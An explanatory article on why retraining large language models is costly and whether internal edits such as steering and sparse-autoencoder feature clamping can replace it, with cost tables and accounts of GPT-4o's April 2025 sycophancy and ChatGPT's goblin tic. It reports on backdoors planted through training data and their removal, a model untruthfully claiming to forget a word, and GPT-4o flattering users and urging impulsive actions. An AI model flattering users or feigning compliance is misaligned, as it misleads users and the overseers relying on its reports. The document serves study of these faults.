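# Why retraining large AI models to remove unwanted behaviour is costly, and whether edits to a model's internals can replace it

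## Retraining, fine-tuning and internal edits: what each one changes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, by running the model on vast amounts of text and making small adjustments that improve its output. A programmer therefore can't correct a fault, such as flattering users or giving different advice to men and women, by rewriting a line of code. Instead, the developer can retrain the model, in whole or in part, or make an internal edit, which means directly changing the model's weights or intermediate calculations, guided by knowledge of what they represent. Interpretability research tries to supply that knowledge.

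### How a model is made

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. The developer takes a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the procedure adjusts the weights θ to maximise

Σ log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

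Here P_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over every position t in the text. A model that predicts these tokens well has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, along with whatever prejudice and bad advice the text contained. It is not yet an assistant, though, and may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

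Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. The developer first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals may track whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users, and their relative weighting shapes the resulting assistant.

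Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so the difference can be measured there. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 to 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. Post-training used about 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), less than a hundredth of the pretraining total.

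### Four ways to correct a model by training

Full retraining repeats pretraining and everything after it, usually on changed data. It is the most thorough remedy, since the new model can avoid learning the unwanted behaviour in the first place. It is also the least selective, because every weight is trained from scratch and the new model may have faults that the old one lacked.

To repeat post-training, developers keep the pretrained model and redo fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with different examples or reward signals. They do this routinely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then a main model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, and each involved new post-training. Because the pretrained model stays the same, anything objectionable it learned from its original text is still there at the start of each round.

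Corrective fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that targets one behaviour in an existing model. The developer collects prompts that bring out the fault, pairs each with a good reply and trains the model on the pairs. The training procedure determines which weights change, and nothing in it prevents those changes from affecting other behaviour.

A developer can return to an earlier version of a model without any training, if that version lacks the fault. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and the switch took about 24 hours. The developer loses whatever the update improved, and the method can't fix a fault that was there from the beginning.

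A developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, without changing the weights. OpenAI did this the night before it began the full rollback. Changing the prompt involves no training or internal edits and takes the least effort to try, so the other methods are worth using only if they work better.

### Activations, layers and directions

While a model processes text, it holds a list of numbers for each token, several thousand of them in a large model. This list is the activation. The model consists of stacked layers, and each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe two additions per layer:

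new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The activation at any depth is therefore the token's starting list of numbers plus everything the layers have added so far.

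A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning on its own, so many researchers work from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, a line through the space of possible activations along which the concept varies.

A toy model whose activations have only two numbers is enough to show the idea. Suppose its average activation is (5, 6) over many flattering replies and (2, 2) over many plain ones. The difference, v = (3, 4), is an arrow from plain to flattering. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives an arrow of length one in the same direction, u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h·u, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far any activation h lies along this direction. For h = (5, 5), it is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The average flattering reply scores 7.8 and the average plain reply 2.8, so a score of 7 suggests flattery. The arithmetic is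 the same for real models, but with longer lists of numbers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes averaging over positive and negative examples of a behaviour as a common way to find v.

### Adding a vector and removing a direction

The simplest internal edit adds a multiple of the arrow to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit, which amplifies the concept when α is positive and suppresses it when α is negative. With α = −1, the toy activation (5, 5) becomes (2, 1), and its flattery score falls from 7 to 2. This method, called steering, leaves the weights unchanged, and the developer can switch it off at any time.

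The formula subtracts the same amount from every activation, whether or not it contains flattery. The average plain reply, (2, 2), would become (−1, −2), with a score of −2.2, which is below the toy model's ordinary range. This is one way steering can do damage. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that the results of steering depend on the choice of layer and direction, and that disturbing a model's activations can degrade its fluency or reasoning.

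Removing a direction avoids the choice of strength:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For (5, 5) the score is 7, so the edit subtracts 7u = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. Every other activation's score also becomes zero, so the model can no longer distinguish flattering replies from plain ones along this line. Plain replies scored 2.8 on average before the edit, so it changes them too. Some edits therefore set the score to a midpoint between the two groups. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, instead first remove from v the part that points along the average ordinary activation, so that ordinary replies score zero on average before the edit.

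Removing a direction at one layer is seldom enough, because later layers can write it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes removing a direction, found at layer 40 of a model, at all 80 layers. The model's tendency to derail in its replies mostly disappeared. Removing a random direction as a control changed the wording of 42 out of 50 replies in one half of the experiment and 44 out of 50 in the other, but the behaviour remained. After the real edit, 9 replies still derailed in one half and 5 in the other, so the direction accounted for most but not all of the behaviour.

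A developer can also make the removal permanent. Each part of a layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying some intermediate list z by a matrix of weights W, so what it adds is Wz. Replace the matrix with

W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

where uᵀW is the row of scores that the columns of W have along u. Each column loses its component along u, exactly as h did above. A column (3, 4) becomes (0, 0), and a column (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). Now uᵀW′ = 0, and whatever z may be, this part of the layer can write nothing along u. To block the direction everywhere, the developer treats every matrix that writes to the stream in this way. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists them: the attention and feed-forward output matrices, and the embedding matrices that supply each token's starting list. The activation is a sum of these contributions,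 so if none of them has a component along u, the total has none. The result is a weight edit. It needs no extra computation when the model runs, and no training.

### Sparse autoencoders and the Golden Gate Bridge

Averaging two sets of examples works only if somebody already has the concept in mind. Sparse autoencoders start from the other end. They rest on a further hypothesis, superposition, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its activations have numbers, by using directions that are almost but not quite perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break the first network's activations into many components, few of them active at once. Its first half computes a strength for each component i, and its second half rebuilds the activation from them:

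f_i(h) = max(0, w_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = b + Σ f_i(h) d_i

Training penalises both the gap between h and the reconstruction ĥ and the total strength of the components. The second penalty pushes most components to zero on any given token. Each component is called a feature, and d_i is its direction. Researchers label a feature after training by reading the passages that activate it most.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such networks on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest network never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

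To test what a feature does, the researchers clamped it. They fixed its strength at a chosen value c on every token, and left the other features and the unexplained remainder unchanged. Written out, this is

h′ = h + (c − f_i(h)) d_i

so clamping is steering along d_i with a strength that adjusts itself to each token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. With that feature at ten times its maximum observed strength, the model described itself as the bridge.

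In May 2024 Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model recommended spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross it on a foggy day. Anthropic contrasted the edit with system prompts and fine-tuning, and called it "a precise, surgical change". That is a fair description of the intervention, which changed one feature out of millions, but the effect on behaviour was broad, and the bridge turned up in replies to most questions, relevant or not. The demonstration also added a habit to the model, which is a different task from removing an unwanted one.

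Another experiment by Templeton and colleagues comes closer to a repair. A user asked the model to forget a word, and the model untruthfully agreed. The researchers looked at which features were active just before the reply and found one for internal conflict. When they clamped it to twice its maximum activation, the model produced the word and explained that it could not really forget. They say they might not have thought to look for this feature in advance. The experiment used only one prompt, but it shows why an inventory of features could be worth having. The expensive work of building the inventory is done once, and finding a relevant feature afterwards may take only a few prompts.

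### The claim and its two conditions

Internal edits need no new training run on the model under repair, so they could be faster and cheaper than retraining. They could also be more precise, since the developer picks the component to change. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new surprises, while a targeted change could fix the flaw and preserve everything else. They concede that such repairs are not yet fully practical, and they ask that any method beat prompting and fine-tuning without degrading other abilities. Adding little computation when the model runs is not enough to meet that standard, because prompting adds little too. Wu (2025) calculates in *On representation steering* that even a 400-token instruction adds well under 1 per cent to a model's computation once the conversation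 reaches a few thousand tokens.

For the argument to hold, somebody must know what to edit, and the edit must change nothing else. In a study of backdoors, Kim and colleagues assumed the first condition and had difficulty meeting the second. Backdoors are behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data and that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The researchers planted six in each of two models of about 4 billion weights. Before any repair, about 99 per cent of triggered prompts produced the planted response. The weight edit cut this to an average of 1.7 per cent in one model and 5 per cent in the other. Corrective fine-tuning on ordinary examples cut it to 69 and 65 per cent, and fine-tuning on triggered prompts paired with ordinary answers cut it to just under 30 per cent in both. The edit also disturbed responses to ordinary prompts much less than fine-tuning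 did.

The edit clearly did better in that case, but the researchers knew the trigger. Without it, they would have had no triggered prompts to average, so they could not have found the direction to remove.

The second condition was harder to meet. In one of the attacks, removing the backdoor direction alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, because the direction overlapped with those that govern refusal of dangerous requests. The same thing happens in the toy model if its refusal direction is r = (1, 0). The activation (5, 5) then scores 5 on refusal. Removing u to reduce flattery changes the activation to (0.8, −0.6), which lowers its refusal score to 0.8.

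There is a way round this. Take s = u − (u·r)r, the part of u that is perpendicular to r, and subtract along s instead:

h′ = h − (h·u) s / |s|²

Here s = (0, 0.8), and (5, 5) becomes (5, −3.75). Flattery now scores zero and refusal still scores 5, but the activation moves further, by 8.75 instead of 7. This distance grows as the two directions get closer. If they coincide, s is zero and no such edit exists. Kim and colleagues applied the same formula to weight matrices, protected four refusal directions at each layer and corrected for drift between layers. The rise in harmful responses fell from 14 points to about 6. Their method did worst when the planted behaviour was itself a refusal to follow harmless instructions. In those cases the direction to remove largely lined up with the directions to keep, and in the hardest case 15.5 per cent of prompts containing the trigger still produced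 the planted refusal.

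## What retraining a frontier model costs, and what an internal edit costs

The case for editing a model instead of retraining it is partly financial. Developers rarely disclose what a training run costs, so most available figures are outside estimates, chiefly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power and money that go into AI. The largest cost of a run is compute, meaning computation and the chips that supply it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so the price of renting one chip for one hour is a convenient unit of cost.

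### The bill for a full run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of compute for research and development in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running its models for users, which the estimate excludes. It also booked $1 billion for research compute, whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the research compute used in 2024 at $2 billion. The total is approximate because the reports were based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with a projection for the last quarter.

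Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the versions OpenAI released. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million. The final runs for all the models OpenAI released over roughly a year cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the $5 billion.

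Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The accounts give total research compute but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu therefore estimated the number of arithmetic operations that went into each released model and converted it to dollars:

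cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for these chips. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves, assumed to be 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. On these assumptions, final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million (about $32 million) and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million (about $27 million). MiniMax's share is less certain because one video model accounts for about 40 per cent of its training compute and could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

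In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of a single frontier training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million.

Company budgets have since grown faster than the 2024 trend for single runs. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If OpenAI still gives half its compute to research, as it did in 2025, and a tenth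 of that half to final runs, its several released models will together cost about $2.5 billion to train this year. Jeetu Patel, the president of the network equipment maker Cisco, put the cost of just one frontier model higher, at $3 billion to $5 billion. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports his remark without a breakdown in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, and he may have been counting experiments as well as the final run.

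### What the final run leaves out

Most research compute at these companies went to small-scale experiments, synthetic training data, and models that were never released. A developer that retrains a model to remove a fault doesn't have to buy all of this again, because it already knows how to build the model. Denain and Wu make the same point about competitors, who can copy what works for a fraction of the original cost. But retraining on the old data would probably bring the fault back, so the developer has to change the data and test on smaller models whether the change works and what else it does. The compute for retraining therefore costs between one and about ten times as much as the final training run, and should be much nearer the low end for a small change to the data.

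Research staff are a further cost. Cottier and colleagues examined four models in detail, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and attributed 29 to 49 per cent of development cost to research staff pay. Staff costs are also substantial in more recent accounts. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first six. The staff figures cover all employees, so they somewhat overstate the cost of researchers.

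Chips that are retraining an old model can't serve customers or train the next one. This matters more when a developer has no chips to spare, as was apparently true of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The investment research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, and that Anthropic blamed a fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Since the expense includes training, each dollar spent on chips that served customers must have brought in more than $1.72 on average. When a developer in that position diverts chips to retraining, it gives up more than it pays to rent them.

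Retraining also takes time. GPT-4.5's training run is assumed to have lasted three to five and a half months, and Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It puts the economic limit at around nine months, because beyond that a rival who starts later, with better methods and cheaper chips, gets a better model for the same money. During retraining, the developer has to either keep the faulty model in use or withdraw it.

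In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developer intends. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also says that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects as well, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

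A late start, however, sets a developer back by less than the length of the pause if other research continues in the meantime. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the pause and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Epoch AI's trends suggest why the delay is so short. Training methods become about three times as efficient each year and chips give about 1.35 times as much computation per dollar, so a run that starts six weeks later gets roughly 17 per cent more out of the same budget. A developer that scraps a finished model and starts again loses much more, because it has already paid for the first run.

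After retraining, the developer also has to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities as well as for the original fault, because a good safety result for the old model is only weak evidence about its replacement. The law may eventually require this. Amodei proposes that companies complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. A full retraining would presumably require both assessments, but it is unclear from his wording whether an edited model would count as new.

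### Repeating post-training

Repeating post-training used to cost far less than repeating pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that, until recently, pretraining most language models took about 100 times as much compute as post-training them. Its illustrative figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, though Epoch suggests in a note that the total was closer to Grok 4's $500 million.

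The ratio began to change around September 2024, when developers learned to get much better results by doing more reinforcement learning. The resulting reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI put the compute for this training at between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the underlying model. It cites one estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months, but thought that pace unlikely to last much more than a year.

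Each operation also costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. The model has to write its answers one token at a time before they can be scored, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. In the main text of their analysis, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage. At 10 per cent, each operation costs two and a half times as much as at the 25 per cent typical of pretraining.

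Retraining also takes labour. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's decision to build GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 partly to the difficulty of scaling up post-training, which takes many experiments and many good training tasks. A developer repeating an existing procedure has already run most of the experiments and has most of the tasks, so it mainly needs to change the examples or reward signals behind the fault and rerun the procedure.

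Developers repeat this stage anyway; OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the next update is already in the budget, adding a correction to it costs little beyond the new examples and the tests, and the main drawback is the wait. Similarly, a company that pretrains a new model every few months can change the data for the next one without paying for an extra run. A developer pays the full price of retraining to make a repair only when the fault is too serious to wait.

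### Where retraining stops being expensive

Retraining a model with a corrective fine-tune takes little compute. The compute needed grows with the number of training tokens. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, whereas a fine-tune on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 10 million. Even on a very large model, that takes a few dozen chip-hours. Some faults can be corrected with far fewer examples, as the experiments on emergent misalignment discussed later show.

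The developer still has to obtain the examples. People may write them, or another model may write them for people to check, and a subtle fault can take several attempts to pin down. An internal edit needs examples too, since finding a direction by averaging takes texts that show the fault and texts that do not. The saving in compute is too small to matter, so any advantage an edit has over fine-tuning would have to come from greater precision or a longer-lasting repair.

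### The bill for an edit

The edit that requires the fewest resources uses a single direction in the model's activations, which the developer can find with a few hundred contrasting texts. Editing the weights to remove that direction permanently takes seconds.

If the developer steers instead, the vector must be added again at every token, but this takes very little computation or memory. In *On representation steering*, Wu calculates the amounts for a model with 7 billion weights and a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. One steering vector adds about 0.0002 per cent to the computation and 0.02 per cent to the memory that the conversation occupies. A 100-token instruction in the prompt takes up about 2.5 per cent of that memory. A small fine-tuning adapter, which is a pair of thin matrices trained alongside the original weights and kept separate from them, adds 0.003 per cent to the computation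 and about 0.4 per cent to the memory. These differences are too small to decide a developer's choice. Wu thinks engineering effort matters more, because the serving software has to store vectors and adapters as extra files and apply them correctly, whereas a prompt is only text.

A sparse autoencoder takes much more computing and storage, because it is a large network that needs its own training. Google DeepMind reported the resources it used to make two collections of them for its openly available Gemma models. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders, covering every layer of models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights and some layers of a model with 27 billion. They used over 20 per cent of the compute that had trained GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, and stored about 22,500 terabytes of activations. Gemma Scope 2, released in December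 2025 for the next generation of Gemma models, required about 110,000 terabytes of storage and the training of more than a trillion weights.

Denain and Wu's formula gives a rough price for the computation. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and Gemma Scope took a fifth of that, or 6.3 × 10²². At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the chips for Gemma Scope would cost about $140,000. Storage could easily cost more. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 22,500 terabytes would cost $450,000 a month, and storing 110,000 terabytes would cost $2.2 million a month. A developer can avoid most of the storage cost by recomputing the activations whenever the training needs them, but this uses more chip time.

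Old features no longer apply after full retraining, which starts from new random weights, because the same concept ends up along a different direction. Post-training changes the model less, and many features may survive it, but the developer has to check which ones did before relying on them. The developer also has to check the labels, since a feature can keep its direction but affect the model's replies differently.

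Every edit needs testing for side effects, whether it uses a feature or a simple direction. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, testing only for the backdoor would have missed the rise in harmful responses. An edit needs nearly as wide a range of tests as a corrective fine-tune, because a small change to the weights or activations may have a large effect on behaviour.

### One model, several repairs

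Suppose a model has 200 billion weights and uses all of them on every token. It has 115 layers, its activations are lists of 12,000 numbers, and its developer pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and running the model takes about two. Pretraining therefore took

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

which is within the range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4o. The chips have the peak speed that Denain and Wu assume and rent for $2 an hour. Utilisation is 25 per cent, except in post-training, where it is 10 per cent, and in testing, where the model only writes replies and it is 5 per cent. Post-training takes a tenth as many operations as pretraining.

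The sparse autoencoder has 34 million features, as many as the largest one Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and learns from 10 billion tokens. The model itself labels each feature from 2,000 tokens of example passages. The prices below leave out staff and storage.

| Job | Assumed work | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Pretraining and post-training | 34 million | $67 million |
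| Repeating post-training | A tenth of pretraining's operations | 6.7 million | $13 million |
| Sparse autoencoders, all layers | 115 networks, with labels | 9.8 million | $20 million |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 34 million features, with labels | 88,000 | $176,000 |
| Corrective fine-tune | 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, three passes | 40 | $81 |
| Finding one direction | 400 texts of 500 tokens | 0.09 | $0.18 |
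| One round of automated tests | 100,000 replies of 2,000 tokens | 450 | $900 |

With 20,000 chips, full retraining would take ten weeks and repeating post-training would take two. The dollar figures depend on assumptions about utilisation and rent. Over the ranges that Denain and Wu use for these, the $54 million of pretraining included in the first row could be anything from $29 million to $135 million. No plausible change in the assumptions would bring it near the price of a fine-tune. The gap also widens as models grow, because developers usually pretrain larger models on more text, while correcting a fault doesn't necessarily take more examples.

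The direction costs $81 less than the fine-tune, and a single round of tests costs about eleven times that difference. If five people spend two weeks on the repair, at $10,000 per person per week, either method costs about $101,000, nearly all of it pay. A developer who could fix the fault with a fine-tune would save less than 0.1 per cent by editing instead.

Sparse autoencoders make financial sense when nobody knows what to correct. One labelled layer costs $176,000. If it helped a developer find the cause of a fault they would otherwise have tried to fix by repeating post-training, it would save about 76 times its cost. If ordinary testing would have found the cause anyway, the developer could have used an $81 fine-tune instead.

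Once the inventory exists, clamping one feature takes little computation, because the developer needs only that feature's own weights and can leave the other 34 million features in storage. But reading every feature on every token would roughly triple the computation needed to run the model, because the half of the network that computes feature strengths has 12,000 × 34 million weights, or about 408 billion, twice as many as the model itself.

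The cost of keeping the inventory current depends heavily on how many of the model's layers it covers. A developer that updated its model five times a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and rebuilt the inventory each time would pay about $880,000 a year to cover one layer. Covering all 115 layers would cost $98 million a year, more than one full retraining.

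## ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins: habits found after release

An easy repair is no use to a developer who doesn't yet know what to correct. OpenAI has published accounts of two unwanted habits in ChatGPT, both of which people discovered by using the model. The first was flattery, which became much worse with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The second was putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors, which grew more common over several models between November 2025 and April 2026.

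### How user ratings tipped the balance

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call all of this behaviour sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

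The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

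A new signal can weaken an old one without altering it, because what counts in reinforcement learning is the total. OpenAI hasn't published its weightings, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the primary signal gives a plain reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a fifth of the total, the plain reply still wins:

plain: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

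flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Now suppose a second change favours flattery just as much and takes another fifth. The primary signal is down to three-fifths, and the order reverses:

plain: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

A developer who tested the two changes separately would have found nothing wrong with either. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the damage.

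The ratings may explain why flattery increased in April, but they probably don't explain where it came from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three small open models. They used three tests, which checked whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, whether it adopted the user's stated opinions, and whether its advice protected the user's self-image. After only pretraining and fine-tuning on example replies, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

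Later training did matter in some cases. Olmo 3 sided with the user's opinion 79.6 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 93.5 per cent when finished. Most of that rise came after preference training, in a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These models are far smaller than GPT-4o, and their developers used different rewards. But if GPT-4o developed in a similar way, the April update strengthened an existing tendency, and undoing it could only restore the earlier level.

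### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

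Expert testers also talked to the model, and some reported that it felt slightly off. They didn't name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the tests it required before launch didn't include one for sycophancy. It launched the new version because the quantitative results were good, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

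Two studies suggest why the numbers were good. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks held up. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, validating advice about their conduct made people less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they rated the validating assistants more highly. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore miss flattery, and an A/B test based on users' approval may count it as an improvement.

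Some people at OpenAI recognised the problem almost at once. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had conceded by 26 April that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Users' complaints spread on social media that weekend. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

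### A new prompt, then the old model

By Sunday OpenAI was sure that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. It replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Simon Willison, a software developer, published the wording before and after in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025).

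An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, initially blamed the old prompt. The company later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other people reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI still credits the new instruction with quickly reducing much of the harm. A prompt can do this because it only has to describe the unwanted behaviour, whatever caused it.

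The habit was still in the weights, however. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, nobody can simply switch the behaviour off. On Monday OpenAI started returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. A rollback requires even less understanding than a prompt. OpenAI had to know only that the fault had arrived with the update, not which change had caused it.

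The rollback also had an advantage over a new fix, because OpenAI already knew how the previous version behaved in public use. For the longer term, OpenAI planned to adjust its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and to add tests for it before each launch. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

Such tests are practical once a company has decided what to look for. Anthropic now uses an automated audit to score its models for sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Wu and colleagues report averages of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5, from about 4,000 investigations of each. Developers can compare such scores across successive models, but the scores don't measure how often everyday users meet flattery.

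### Goblins in the numbers

OpenAI took months to trace ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but doesn't give the starting levels. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

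Nobody could have identified this habit from a single reply, since one goblin in a metaphor is harmless. Wu and colleagues propose measuring a verbal tic by its incidence:

incidence = responses containing the pattern / all eligible responses

Anyone with access to the logs can quickly work this out for "goblin", but only if they think to check that word. OpenAI added it to the list because one employee happened to notice it.

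Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at where they came from. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, and one of these, called Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

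(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

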